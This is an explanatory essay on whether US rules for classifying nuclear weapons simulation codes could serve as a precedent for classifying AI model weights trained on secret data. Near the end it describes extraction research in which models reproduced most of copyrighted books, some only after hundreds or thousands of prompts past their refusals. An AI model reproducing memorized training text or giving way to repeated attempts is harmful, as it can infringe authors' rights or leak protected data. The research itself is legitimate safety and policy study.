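# Classified weapons physics codes as a precedent for classifying AI model weights

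## What weapons simulation codes and model weights are

A weapons code is a computer program that simulates how a nuclear weapon works. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three US weapons laboratories, have written and refined such programs for decades. The codes matter more now than during the Cold War because the United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since September 1992. The laboratories now judge the condition of ageing warheads from simulations, old test records and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The government classifies some of the codes. Others are unclassified but export-controlled, so sharing them with certain countries or their citizens requires authorization. The best known of these is MCNP, a Los Alamos program that simulates how neutrons, photons and other particles travel through matter.

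People can copy and run the weights of a trained AI model, as they can a weapons code, and the weights may also contain knowledge of weapons. The US government now runs commercial AI models on classified networks and plans to train some of them on secret data, so officials have to decide how to categorize the weights and which rules apply to them. The long practice of controlling weapons codes is an obvious precedent. How much it helps depends on what codes and weights contain and what the law protects.

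### Solver, data library and input deck

A physics code has three parts. The solver carries out the numerical method. The data library holds tables of material and nuclear properties that the solver reads. The input deck describes the particular object and conditions to simulate. Usually, programmers write the solver, nuclear physicists measure and compile the data, and the user writes the deck. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *How To Get The MCNP Code* lists the runnable program and the nuclear data libraries as separate items.

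A small shielding problem shows how the parts fit together. A beam of neutrons strikes a slab 4 cm thick, head-on. The slab absorbs neutrons at a rate of 0.5 per centimeter and never deflects them, so a very thin layer of thickness dx absorbs a neutron with probability 0.5 dx. The fraction still travelling after x centimeters is e^(−0.5x), which means that e^−2, or about 13.5%, of the neutrons get through the slab.

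MCNP uses Monte Carlo simulation, which reaches the same number through repeated random trials. For each neutron, the solver draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and converts it into the distance the neutron would travel before the material absorbed it, −ln(u)/0.5 centimeters. A draw of 0.30 gives 2.4 cm, so the neutron stops inside the slab, while a draw of 0.10 gives 4.6 cm, so it escapes through the far side. The solver repeats this for a million neutrons and counts those that escape. The count averages about 135,300, with a standard deviation of about 340, so a single run typically finds the fraction to within about 0.25%. Halving that error takes four times as many neutrons.

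The solver calculates the figure of 0.5 per centimeter by multiplying values from the data library and the input deck. For each kind of atom, the data library gives a cross section, which is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to a neutron. The input deck gives the number of atoms in each cubic centimeter.

| Quantity | Value | Part of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness of the slab | 4 cm | Input deck |
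| Atoms per cubic centimeter | 10^23 | Input deck |
| Neutrons to simulate | 1,000,000 | Input deck |
| Absorption cross section of one atom | 5 × 10^−24 cm² | Data library |
| Rule that turns a random number into a distance | −ln(u) ÷ absorption per cm | Solver |
| Fraction that gets through | 0.135, give or take 0.0003 | Output |

The input deck contains everything specific to this slab. A user can model a hospital wall instead by changing the deck, without changing the solver.

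A formula can solve this example without a computer. But real neutrons bounce, lose energy with each bounce and sometimes split a nucleus, which releases more neutrons, and the cross sections change with the neutron's energy. Most real objects have no such formula. Brute-force simulation also quickly becomes inaccurate as the slab gets thicker. A slab 20 cm thick lets through only about 45 neutrons in a million, so the same run would be off by about 15%. Much of the skill in writing a Monte Carlo code lies in concentrating computer time on the rare particles that matter without biasing the result.

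### Transport codes, hydrodynamics codes and design codes

MCNP is a radiation transport code. It calculates how particles move and interact inside an object whose shape and density the user has fixed in advance. Reactor engineers, medical physicists and radiation shield designers can all use it, and it is general in that the solver makes no assumption about which of them is using it.

Hydrodynamics codes simulate matter in motion. The name refers to fluids because even a metal flows rather like a liquid under enough pressure. The solver divides the material into small cells and advances time in tiny steps, updating each cell's density, velocity and energy at every step so that mass, momentum and energy balance. Unlike a transport code's data library, its library consists mainly of equations of state, tables that give the pressure of a material at a given density and temperature. Los Alamos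 can compare such calculations with experiments. Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* describes a facility there that uses giant x-ray machines to film mock materials as they implode.

A full weapons design code joins both kinds of solver, and others, in one calculation, because the processes affect each other as they happen. Moving material changes density, density changes the paths of the neutrons, and the energy from nuclear reactions moves the material again. A transport code alone can calculate how neutrons behave in an object at rest, but it cannot follow the object through an explosion or predict the yield. Design codes also include decades of adjustments, not found in textbooks, based on the results of real nuclear tests. They need very large computers as well. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) credits its El Capitan supercomputer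 with making it possible to model weapons at high resolution and to estimate the uncertainty in their performance.

### Restricted Data, "born secret" and export control

Most secret knowledge about nuclear weapons falls under its own statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946. The act created a category called Restricted Data. *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), a Department of Energy booklet for people who write or review classified documents, defines it as all data on three subjects: designing, making or using atomic weapons; producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium); and generating energy with that material. The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. For example, civilian reactors belong to the third subject, but the department has declassified all information on the design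 and operation of commercial, test and research reactors.

Data on the subjects listed in the definition are Restricted Data from the moment they exist, whoever produced them, until the government releases them. Lawyers call this idea "born secret" or "born classified", because no official has to decide to classify the data. Ordinary classified information, which the government calls National Security Information, rests on an executive order, and an official with the proper authority has to decide that it needs protection. The booklet gives an example of how Restricted Data can be created. Raw intelligence on another country's nuclear program may be ordinary classified information, but a US expert's analysis of it can reveal American technology and so become Restricted Data, even if the expert only states whether the foreign design would work.

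Taken literally, the definition also covers a weapon design that a private citizen works out from public sources. Whether the Constitution allows this is unsettled. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, and no appeals court ruled on the constitutional question.

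Restricted Data also stays classified longer than other secrets, and fewer people may see it. Documents that contain only National Security Information are normally declassified automatically on a set date or event, while documents with Restricted Data always need a review first, which only Energy Department reviewers can complete. The department has two clearances, L and Q, and someone with an L may read Secret National Security Information but needs a Q to read Secret Restricted Data.

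People often confuse export control with classification, but export control is much less restrictive. A classified file must stay on approved systems, and only cleared people with a need to know may open it, so giving it to an uncleared American is an offense. An export-controlled file is unclassified and can be kept on an ordinary university computer, but the law restricts which countries and foreign nationals may receive it. MCNP is export-controlled, and its distribution terms reflect this. US citizens may request the source code, while others generally do better to request only the runnable program.

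### What model weights are

Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how an AI model responds. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* defines them as "the parameters that represent the model's learning". Large models have many billions of them. It is easiest to see how training sets weights in a model that has only one.

If nobody knows the absorption figure in the shielding problem, a model can learn it from a measurement. Suppose an experimenter finds that a slab 2 cm thick lets through a fraction e^−1, or 0.37, of the neutrons. The model has a single weight, w, and predicts the exponent for a slab of thickness x as w times x, so the right prediction for this slab is 1. Training starts from an arbitrary value, say w = 0, which predicts 0. The training program computes the error as the square of the difference between the predicted and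 measured exponents, then moves w a little in the direction that reduces it. With a step size of 0.1, w goes from 0 to 0.4, then to 0.48, then to 0.496, and it settles at 0.5, which is the absorption figure, although no one typed it in.

Training a language model follows the same procedure on a far larger scale. The training program gives the model a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next word or word fragment with the real one, and adjusts all the weights slightly to make the real one more likely. It repeats this over trillions of words. After training ends, the weights change only if somebody trains the model further. When a user asks a question, the computer combines the text of the question with the weights to produce a reply, without changing the weights.

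The parts of an AI model correspond roughly to the parts of a simulation code. The user's prompt corresponds to the input deck, and the weights correspond to the data library and most of the solver, since they hold both facts and ways of working with facts. The software that runs the model is a short, mostly public program. Anyone can read the 0.5 directly from the one-weight model. In a large model, such a fact is spread over a great many weights that each serve other purposes too, and there is no table where a reviewer could find and redact it.

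### Commercial models on classified machines

The weapons laboratories already have commercial model weights on their classified computers. OpenAI agreed to deploy a reasoning model on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for researchers from all three laboratories. Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network in 2025, and that August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that the machine was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. The planned work included studies of how plutonium ages. Los Alamos expects Mission, its next large machine for weapons simulation, to begin operating in 2027 and to run only classified work.

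The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the laboratories, has since used a commercial frontier model to help design Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. NNSA administrator Brandon Williams (2026) described some of the terms in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, an article for the website War on the Rocks. He wrote that the laboratories operate the model under license, with guardrails configured for national security uses, and load it onto air-gapped classified computers, which have no connection to outside networks. He added that only the US government receives the outputs.

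The Pentagon runs commercial models on a larger scale. In July 2025 it signed prototype contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on documents that *The Intercept* sued to obtain, reports that these contracts became the basis of the AI tools now on the department's classified networks. Anthropic's Claude was already on those networks through a 2024 deal, using infrastructure that Palantir and Amazon Web Services operate (Fortune, 2026). In May 2026 the department announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. The approval covers networks for Secret data and a further tier for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026).

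Anthropic was missing from that list. It had insisted on contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon rejected those terms and designated the company a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified AI work had moved to other vendors' models by September 2026, and that he expected to finish that month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reports that the two sides were still in court over the designation.

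In most of these arrangements, as far as the public record shows, a finished model processes classified material and answers questions about it. The material passes through the computer's memory without changing the weights. In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review*, citing one unnamed US defense official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarizes the terms. An accredited data center would host a copy of the model and the data. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a clearance. The Pentagon would first test the approach on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. These were only plans, and the agreements announced in May refer to deployment.

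Even so, Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised an objection to the plan that is central to the comparison with codes. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, he thought a public leak unlikely because the trained versions would stay inside the military, but he worried that if the whole department used one model, people could get answers drawn from secrets above their clearance. A file server can keep an intelligence report in a folder that only some people may open, whereas training mixes the report into the same weights that serve everyone.

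The examples in the Pentagon plan, surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, would mostly count as National Security Information. The NNSA's data are largely Restricted Data, and the agency also seems to be preparing to train AI on them. In December 2025, a week after the White House launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up science with AI, NNSA (2025) asked industry for ideas on developing and deploying classified AI and on preparing data to train it. A $10 million pilot with Amazon Web Services to test AI in a classified cloud followed in January, according to FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) opened a larger cloud, also with Amazon, the first with an enterprise-wide authorization to process Secret Restricted Data. It will link the laboratories and production plants and house the agency's first Genesis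 work.

The announcement of that cloud mentions simulation and data analysis but not training a model on Restricted Data. NNSA officials have openly said they want to do that, though. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing programs at the agency, told Sandia Lab News that it will need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on its classified datasets. The three laboratories have already built a joint prototype by exchanging weights while each kept its data in-house. Genesis will also use AI to search the Energy Department's archive of classified experiments and weapons tests, and Scientific American counts seven of its 26 published challenges as concerning nuclear weapons and national security.

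Simulation output may also become training data. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a loop in which AI helps design simulations, the laboratories' supercomputers run them, and the results are used to train the AI. CSIS says those supercomputers can model weapons effects, among other things. If the laboratories run that loop with a classified code, the model's weights will depend partly on results that the laboratories would today review and mark as Restricted Data.

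## Which parts of a weapons code are classified

The legal definition of Restricted Data covers information and does not mention computer programs. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines information as facts, data or knowledge, as opposed to the medium that holds them. A file is classified matter if it contains or reveals a classified fact, so officials have to assess separately what the solver, the data library and the input deck reveal. Most solvers are unclassified, unless they belong to a weapon design program or an official links them to one. Data libraries are secret where they describe materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion. The input deck for a weapon is almost always secret.

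### A list of topics from the 1990s

The most specific public guidance on codes is a list, published by the Department of Energy in the 1990s, that marks each subject "unclassified" or "classified". The surviving copy is undated, but the list probably dates from 1994, during the Openness Initiative, a declassification campaign that Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary had just begun. It lists the number, names, dates and places of all US nuclear tests as unclassified, and the department kept about 200 tests secret until December 1993. It also cites the official register of tests as "Announced United States Nuclear Tests", and the department dropped the word "announced" from that title at the end of 1994.

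The table lists the rulings relevant to codes. Opacity, in the last row, measures how strongly a material absorbs radiation passing through it.

| Subject | Unclassified | Classified |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of hydrodynamics and radiation transport | Basic theory, when nobody is applying it to nuclear explosives | Work that reveals an interest in weapon design or is important to it |
| Transport codes | Theory, methods and codes in general | Codes "authoritatively identified as used or useful for nuclear weapon design" |
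| Codes developed or used for weapon design | Their names | Every other description of them |
| Link between an unclassified code and weapons | That some unspecified design codes include multidimensional hydrodynamics, radiation transport and fusion | That a particular unclassified code is used or useful for weapon design |
| Codes from unclassified programs, and their results | Those that reveal nothing classified | Those that reveal classified equations of state, opacities or design information |

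Under this list, the same mathematics can be classified or unclassified depending on where it appears. A Monte Carlo routine like the one in the slab example is unclassified in a textbook or a hospital's planning software. Inside a design code it comes under the third row, which protects everything about the code except its name. A practical reason for the difference is that programmers tune numbers in a design code until it matches a nuclear test, and a reader can learn something about the test from those numbers. The list classifies detailed measurements of how a device performed, so the program text can contain secrets that one would expect to find only in the data library.

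Most of the data a neutron transport code uses is public, because reactor designers need the same cross sections and laboratories publish them. The secrets in data libraries are mainly some of the equations of state and opacities. Astrophysicists and engineers routinely use both kinds of table. The Department of Energy's booklet for document reviewers lists "equation of state" as a key word, but reviewers are supposed to refer a document only if the phrase comes up in connection with the design, use or testing of nuclear weapons. The booklet's example of this principle is the word "barrier", which is sensitive in a paper on uranium enrichment but harmless in one on fences.

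The rulings on input decks are the simplest. The list classifies the arrangement, masses, shapes and dimensions of materials suitable for a nuclear weapon, even for primitive or obsolete designs. An input deck for a transport code consists largely of shapes, materials and densities, so a deck that describes a warhead contains the same kind of information as a design drawing. *Nuclear Weapons Restricted Data Downloaded by Dr. Lee onto Portable Tapes*, a chart of the files that the Los Alamos physicist Wen Ho Lee copied, calls the input files "electronic blueprints".

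### What the current regulation presumes

In 1997 the department issued a regulation, Part 1045, that set out in general terms what is and is not Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's final rule *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) replaced it with a revised version. The presumptions now stand in section 1045.80, in the subpart that the Code of Federal Regulations heads *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*. (FRD and TFNI are related categories, for the military use of weapons and for intelligence on foreign nuclear programs.)

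The presumptions do not mention codes, yet they line up well with the three parts of one:

- **Solver.** Mathematics, engineering, and theoretical and experimental physics are presumed unclassified, as part of basic science.
- **Data library.** The regulation presumes that material properties are Restricted Data if they occur under the conditions of a nuclear explosion and are "principally useful only for design and analysis of nuclear weapons". The properties of uranium, plutonium and most of their alloys at ordinary temperature and pressure are presumed unclassified.
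- **Input deck.** Detailed designs and specifications of nuclear explosives are presumed to be Restricted Data, whether the weapon is in the stockpile or retired. For civilian power reactors the presumption runs the other way.

Even data on a material's properties under the extreme conditions inside a nuclear explosion can fall outside the presumption of classification if astronomers or fusion researchers also have a substantial use for it.

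The regulation does not include the list's rulings on use. Its presumptions do not say that descriptions of design codes are secret, and they omit the rule on codes "authoritatively identified". These rulings may still apply, because presumptions are only a starting point for officials deciding whether to classify new information. Day-to-day decisions follow detailed classification guides, which at Los Alamos only trained classifiers may hold. The public cannot check whether the guides still contain the rulings of the 1990s.

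The director of the department's Office of Classification decides whether to classify information that no guide covers. To classify it, the director must find that it fits the definition of Restricted Data and that its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the common defense and security. The director weighs seven criteria in section 1045.70, including whether knowledgeable observers already know the information so well that classifying it would make the system look foolish, whether it would significantly help another country toward a weapon, and whether publication would benefit public discussion or economic growth. If significant doubt remains, the director may not classify the information. Until the director decides, everyone must treat it as Restricted Data.

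Under this scheme, a new general-purpose solver has a good chance of staying public. A better method for tracking particles through matter, for example, is basic science with benefits outside the weapons program, and both facts weigh against classifying it. A new table of plutonium properties at explosion pressures is less likely to stay public.

In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) published a rule, subject to public objections, under which the regulation, Part 1045, would expire five years after July 13, 2026 unless the department extends it. The rule carries out a White House order to put expiry dates on energy regulations. The department gave most of the affected parts one year, but allowed five for those that protect classified information, staff and sites. Restricted Data would remain secret even if Part 1045 expired, because the Atomic Energy Act defines the category.

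### Association, compilation and the official who says too much

Two or more unclassified facts can make a classified statement when combined in a specific way, which the regulation calls classification by association. In the slab example, suppose that the absorption figure of 0.5 per centimeter were secret. One document lists the slab's thickness as 4 cm, and another lists the fraction of particles that got through as 13.5%. Neither document alone reveals the absorption figure, because a thin slab of a strong absorber and a thick slab of a weak one can let through the same fraction. Anyone with both documents can divide −ln(0.135) by 4 and get 0.5. If the fraction comes from a million simulated particles, with an error of about 0.25%, the calculated absorption figure is correct to within about 0.13%.

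Under classification by compilation, a large number of similar pieces of information, each unclassified, can deserve protection because of their selection, arrangement or completeness. A set of unclassified test problems for a solver might qualify if somebody had picked exactly the problems that matter for a weapon. Classifiers need more authority to classify a compilation than an association. They may do it only if a guide has a topic that covers the collection; otherwise the director decides. They also may not mark individual paragraphs of such a document as secret or open, because no single paragraph holds the secret. Sinkula (2018), in *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, adds that the document must carry a notice forbidding its use as a source for other classification decisions.

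An unclassified code can become sensitive by association, even if its contents don't change. Suppose that a university group publishes a transport code, and a weapon designer then says at a conference that the laboratory relies on it. The code and the laboratory's interest in weapons are both public, but the 1990s list classifies the link between them. Once an authoritative person has made that link, the code itself is also classified under the list. Sinkula warns that even an e-mail reply can create a classified association when the recipient adds comments to the original message.

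The department applies the same reasoning to leaks. People with access to Restricted Data may not confirm or expand on the accuracy or status of suspected secrets that appear in the open literature, because a comment showing that a leak is genuine can do more damage than the leak itself.

It is unclear how much this rule protects. Physicists abroad can guess that Los Alamos uses the transport codes it writes, and a program that thousands of people already have cannot be recalled. The regulation partly reflects this, since the director may classify new information in a subject that the department has already declassified, but not if the information has spread widely in the open literature. The better argument for the rule is that an official endorsement would help a foreign program choose among dozens of public codes and methods, most of which would take years to adapt and check. That argument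 is strong for an obscure code with an unusual method but weak for a standard tool that any competent group would have picked anyway.

### One solver, three runs

These rules are easiest to see when the solver stays the same and everything around it changes, as with a general transport solver that the laboratory has released in unclassified, export-controlled form.

A user who loads public cross sections and writes an input deck for a civilian power reactor can run the whole job on a university computer, because the design is presumed unclassified and the results reveal nothing secret. The program itself remains under export control. If the user models a submarine reactor instead, the deck becomes classified even though the solver and data library are the same, because features of naval reactors that civilian ones do not share are presumed to be Restricted Data.

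**Classified material data.** Next the user replaces the public library with a table of opacities for conditions that only nuclear explosions produce, and calculates how x-rays pass through a plain slab. The deck still describes no weapon, but the table is classified, so the job has to move to an approved machine. The output also needs protection if a reader could work out the table from it, as in the division above. The laboratory's unclassified copy of the solver is unaffected, but if a programmer builds the table into the runnable program for convenience, that version of the program becomes classified matter too.

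Finally, the user goes back to the public cross sections and writes an input deck that describes a warhead. The deck is the only source of secret data in the calculation, but it is enough to make the run classified. The results may also be secret, because the list classifies the actual spectrum of neutrons that a weapon emits. The record of the run also connects a named, unclassified code with weapon design, and the list treats that connection as itself secret. The run leaves the solver file bit-for-bit unchanged.

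The commercial AI models on classified machines are much like the solver in the weapon run. Training a model on classified data is more like building the opacity table into the program, except that the developer can't remove the data by recompiling and would have to go back to a version from before the training.

### The Sigma categories

A clearance does not entitle a person to see everything at that level. The person must also have a need to know, meaning that their job calls for the particular information. For nuclear weapon data, the Department of Energy divided need to know by subject into numbered categories called Sigmas, and one of its orders defined the early ones (Department of Energy, 1980). According to *Sigma Category Definitions*, a compilation by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Sigma 1 covered the theory of operation and complete design of thermonuclear weapons,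 and Sigma 2 covered the same for fission weapons. Sigma 3 covered manufacturing, and Sigma 4 covered the logistics of testing. None of these definitions singled out computer codes, and a code took the category of its subject.

In July 2011 the Department of Energy's order *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* abolished Sigma categories 1 to 5 and 9 to 13. It kept three narrow categories. Sigma 14 covers ways to set off a weapon without authorization or to stop its authorized use, Sigma 15 covers the devices that guard against unauthorized use, and Sigma 20 covers improvised nuclear devices. The order also created Sigma 18, which covers information that would let another country build a credible weapon from a proven US design with little or no testing of its own.

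Sigma 18 listed two kinds of weapon design code alongside the complete designs of weapons and their stages. The first was codes with one-dimensional hydrodynamics and radiation transport together with fission or fusion burn. The second was codes with two- or three-dimensional capabilities, for which the order did not specify the physics. A one-dimensional code treats the object as perfectly symmetrical, like an onion, so that conditions vary only with distance from the center. A two-dimensional code allows for an object that is round about one axis, like a bottle, and a three-dimensional code allows for any shape. A three-dimensional transport code for general use fit neither description because it was not a weapon design code.

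The order's definition of a "complete design" is also an example of compilation. It was a collection of documents that together gave a weapon's materials, masses, dimensions and contours in enough detail to copy it. Only the collection needed the Sigma 18 mark. Once separated, each document went back to its own classification, which could still be Secret.

Sigma 18 did little to restrict access within the weapons complex, though. People there with a Q clearance and a need to know had access by default, and under the order the category was "not a managed program" inside the complex. Sigmas 14, 15 and 20, by contrast, required approval for each individual. Outsiders, such as staff from the Pentagon and other agencies, needed formal approval for Sigma 18. Officials had to log each approval within five working days, and visitors normally had to apply at least 15 working days ahead.

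On August 5, 2026, the Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026) abolished Sigma 18, which the department's booklet for reviewers, dated that May, still listed as current. The same day, the department approved two new orders that keep the other three categories. *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) covers Sigmas 14 and 15, and *Nuclear Counterterrorism* (2026) covers Sigma 20.

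The passage that ends Sigma 18 describes its former contents but gives no reason for dropping it, and the department does not seem to have explained the decision elsewhere. The 2011 order suggests a possible reason, though this is a guess. Nobody managed the category inside the complex, reviewing and marking documents took effort, and the category added no hurdle for most of the people who handled design codes.

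Design codes did not lose their classification. They remain nuclear weapon data, and what protects them now is the set of rules for all such data:

- Secret Restricted Data on weapons requires a Q clearance, or for outsiders a final Top Secret or Secret clearance plus a briefing on Restricted Data.
- Some Secret and Top Secret design information also counts as Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information, a label for what reveals how a weapon or its components work. Under the new order, outsiders need a final Top Secret clearance and a further briefing to see it. In 2011, Pentagon staff with a Secret clearance and that briefing could.
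- A network may hold weapon data only if its controls limit each item to people with the right clearance and a need to know for that specific item.
- Every Top Secret item is accountable, so the holder must keep track of each copy.

The new order also requires the label for critical design information on all weapon data that qualify, whereas the department used to put it on documents going to the Pentagon. For a design code that qualifies, the label may replace part of what Sigma 18 did for outsiders, and it is stricter in one respect.

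In another respect, dropping Sigma 18 loosens control over design codes. The new order bans Sigma data from SIPRNet, the Pentagon's main network for Secret information, and that ban would have covered design codes if Sigma 18 still existed. Now the only network rule that applies to them is the general one, which requires access controls but doesn't prohibit any particular network. Unmodified documents with obsolete Sigma marks can keep them until someone distributes the documents, so copies of codes labeled Sigma 18 may stay in use for years.

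### Splitting a code, and programs that stand in for one

The laboratories could reduce the burden of secrecy by keeping the classified physics in separate files and leaving the rest of a code open. For documents, the regulation encourages authors to move Restricted Data into a classified addendum when it is important to give the public as much as possible or when doing so simplifies handling. The three-part structure of a transport code separates the classified material in the same way, almost by accident, which lets Los Alamos distribute MCNP to reactor engineers around the world.

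Under what Sinkula calls the Keystone Principle, nobody may divide classified information into components that are all unclassified. For example, an author may not split a secret relation between thickness and transmission across two open reports. A split is legitimate only if the classified part contains the whole secret.

Public accounts of full design codes that follow this pattern, with an open framework and plug-in modules for the classified physics, are scarce. They may be scarce because of the 1990s list. If every description of a design code except its name is classified, a diagram showing which modules are secret would itself be secret. Software engineers have good reason to split programs this way, because they could develop and debug most of the code on ordinary computers with uncleared colleagues. It is hard to establish from outside how far the laboratories do this for design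 codes.

The laboratories do openly release small programs that imitate the computing behavior of large ones. Lawrence Livermore's LULESH is a short hydrodynamics program that solves a single problem, a blast wave spreading from a point through a gas. The problem has a known mathematical solution, so the answer is not secret. LULESH interests computer makers because the way it moves numbers through memory resembles what much larger hydrodynamics codes do. Los Alamos's SNAP copies the workload and communication pattern of PARTISN, a Los Alamos transport code, but contains no real physics data. A chip designer can use SNAP to find out how fast a new processor would run such a code without learning anything about any material.

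The Department of Energy has given universities unclassified problems to work on instead of altered versions of its weapons codes. In 1997 it began paying five universities to build large simulations of subjects such as exploding stars, solid rocket motors and accidental fires. These simulations need many of the same methods as weapons codes, including coupled hydrodynamics and burning, and students of any nationality could publish the results. The work trained people and tested numerical methods openly, but it could not show whether a method works on a warhead. Cleared staff had to test that on their own machines.

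## Whether model weights can be classified under the same rules

A file of model weights clearly counts as "matter". The Code of Federal Regulations defines matter to include electronic data at rest or in transit, and any representation of data "regardless of physical form or characteristics". In 2018 the Department of Energy replaced the word "document" in the regulation with "matter", which removed the possible objection that weights are not a document. Whether the file is classified depends on whether it "contains or reveals" classified information. The regulation defines neither verb. Both are easy to apply to a report because a reviewer can read it, but nobody can identify a fact by reading billions of weights.

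The answer also affects who may decide whether weights are classified, because a derivative classifier may mark a file that contains facts already listed in a guide but may not rule that a new fact is secret.

### What "contains" and "reveals" could mean

Suppose again that the absorption figure of 0.5 per centimeter from the slab example were secret. The file for the one-weight model that learned it holds only the number 0.5, so it literally contains the secret. Now suppose the model has two weights, a and b, and predicts the exponent for a slab of thickness x as a × b × x. If training starts from a = 1 and b = 0 and moves in small steps, it settles at about a = 1.099 and b = 0.455. If it starts from a = 2 and b = 0, it settles at about a = 2.015 and b = 0.248. The two files have no number in common, and neither contains 0.5. But the weights in each file multiply to 0.5, so anyone who runs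 either model for a slab 1 cm thick gets the secret figure.

It would be odd to call only the first of the three files classified, so a file must be able to contain a secret that isn't written out in it. A large model is like the two-weight model, except that nobody knows which weights to multiply.

Model weights can be compared to an encrypted file, which contains its message in some sense because the right key recovers it. Agencies still send classified messages over ordinary networks once approved equipment has encrypted them, because a reader without the key can recover nothing. Weights have no key, and a model that can state a fact will state it to anyone who asks the right question unless its training or a filter stops it. A person who holds the weights can usually remove both obstacles. The practical question is therefore how much a person with the weights could recover, which researchers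 can measure.

### How much text researchers have recovered

Most of the evidence comes from copyright disputes, in which authors and AI companies argue over whether models hold copies of books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) separates two ideas that match the regulation's verbs fairly well. Extraction means getting a model to reproduce specific training text in its output. Memorization is broader and covers reconstructing the text by examining the model in any way. If a model outputs a long, distinctive passage that it had no other access to, its weights must have held the passage. Failing to extract a passage doesn't show that it is absent from the weights.

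Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers have used for training. They took a passage of 100 tokens (words or word fragments), gave the model the first 50, and computed the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters, which meant about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby*. Because they had the weights, they could compute each probability in a single pass through the model instead of generating thousands of answers.

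A passage counted as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing it, or about one try in a thousand. This standard is demanding because a model that gives every correct token a 90% chance still gets 50 in a row right only about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, a version of Meta's Llama 1 reached 35%, so reproducing it would take about three tries on average.

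Across more than 3,000 experiments, most of the models had memorized little of most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, another Meta model, had memorized *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter book's first chapter, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because outsiders can only send them questions, and developers train them to refuse some requests. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking until it stopped or refused. Their score counts only long passages reproduced nearly word for word. The table shows the results for one run per model on the first Harry Potter book.

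| Model | Share of the book recovered | Attempts needed before the model complied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | Complied at once |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | Complied at once |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less of the text. However, they recovered at least 94% of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of them in the public domain. The figure for GPT-4.1 is low partly because the model refused to continue past the first chapter, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether its weights contained the rest of the book.

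These results apply only partly to secrets, because the studies measure copied wording, which copyright protects, while classification protects facts. A model that gave the thickness of a secret component in its own words would score zero on these tests. A model that recited a whole secret report but got the thickness wrong would score close to 100%. Famous books are also widely quoted online, which is probably one reason models memorize them. A secret report that appeared once among trillions of words would be much less likely to be memorized in full, although a laboratory training on a small classified collection would probably train on each document several times.

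The researchers also had an advantage over a spy, because they owned the book and could check each answer against it. If a model gives the right figure only once in a thousand tries, someone who doesn't already know the figure can't pick it out. If it gives the right figure one time in three and the wrong answers are scattered, ten tries will probably be enough. A probability of 0.1% is thus good evidence that the weights contain a passage, but weak evidence that they would reveal it to a stranger. The regulation covers containing as well as revealing, so a strict official could classify the weights anyway.

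Courts have begun to face a similar question in copyright cases. Ahmed and colleagues report that a German court ruled, in a case between the music rights society GEMA and OpenAI, that text memorized in a model can be an infringing copy even apart from the model's output. That ruling was under appeal when they wrote. Two American judges had held that training can be fair use, but neither had seen evidence that the models could reproduce substantial parts of the plaintiffs' books.

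### A model fine-tuned on Restricted Data

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, specialized collection of data. If a weapons laboratory fine-tunes a model on Restricted Data, it must protect the weights before anyone has examined them. The regulation requires holders of matter that might contain Restricted Data to protect it at the highest classification level and category it could contain until a reviewer has examined it. This duty doesn't depend on what the holder believes. The department dropped that condition when it revised the regulation in 2018, explaining that the holder's belief might be unreliable.

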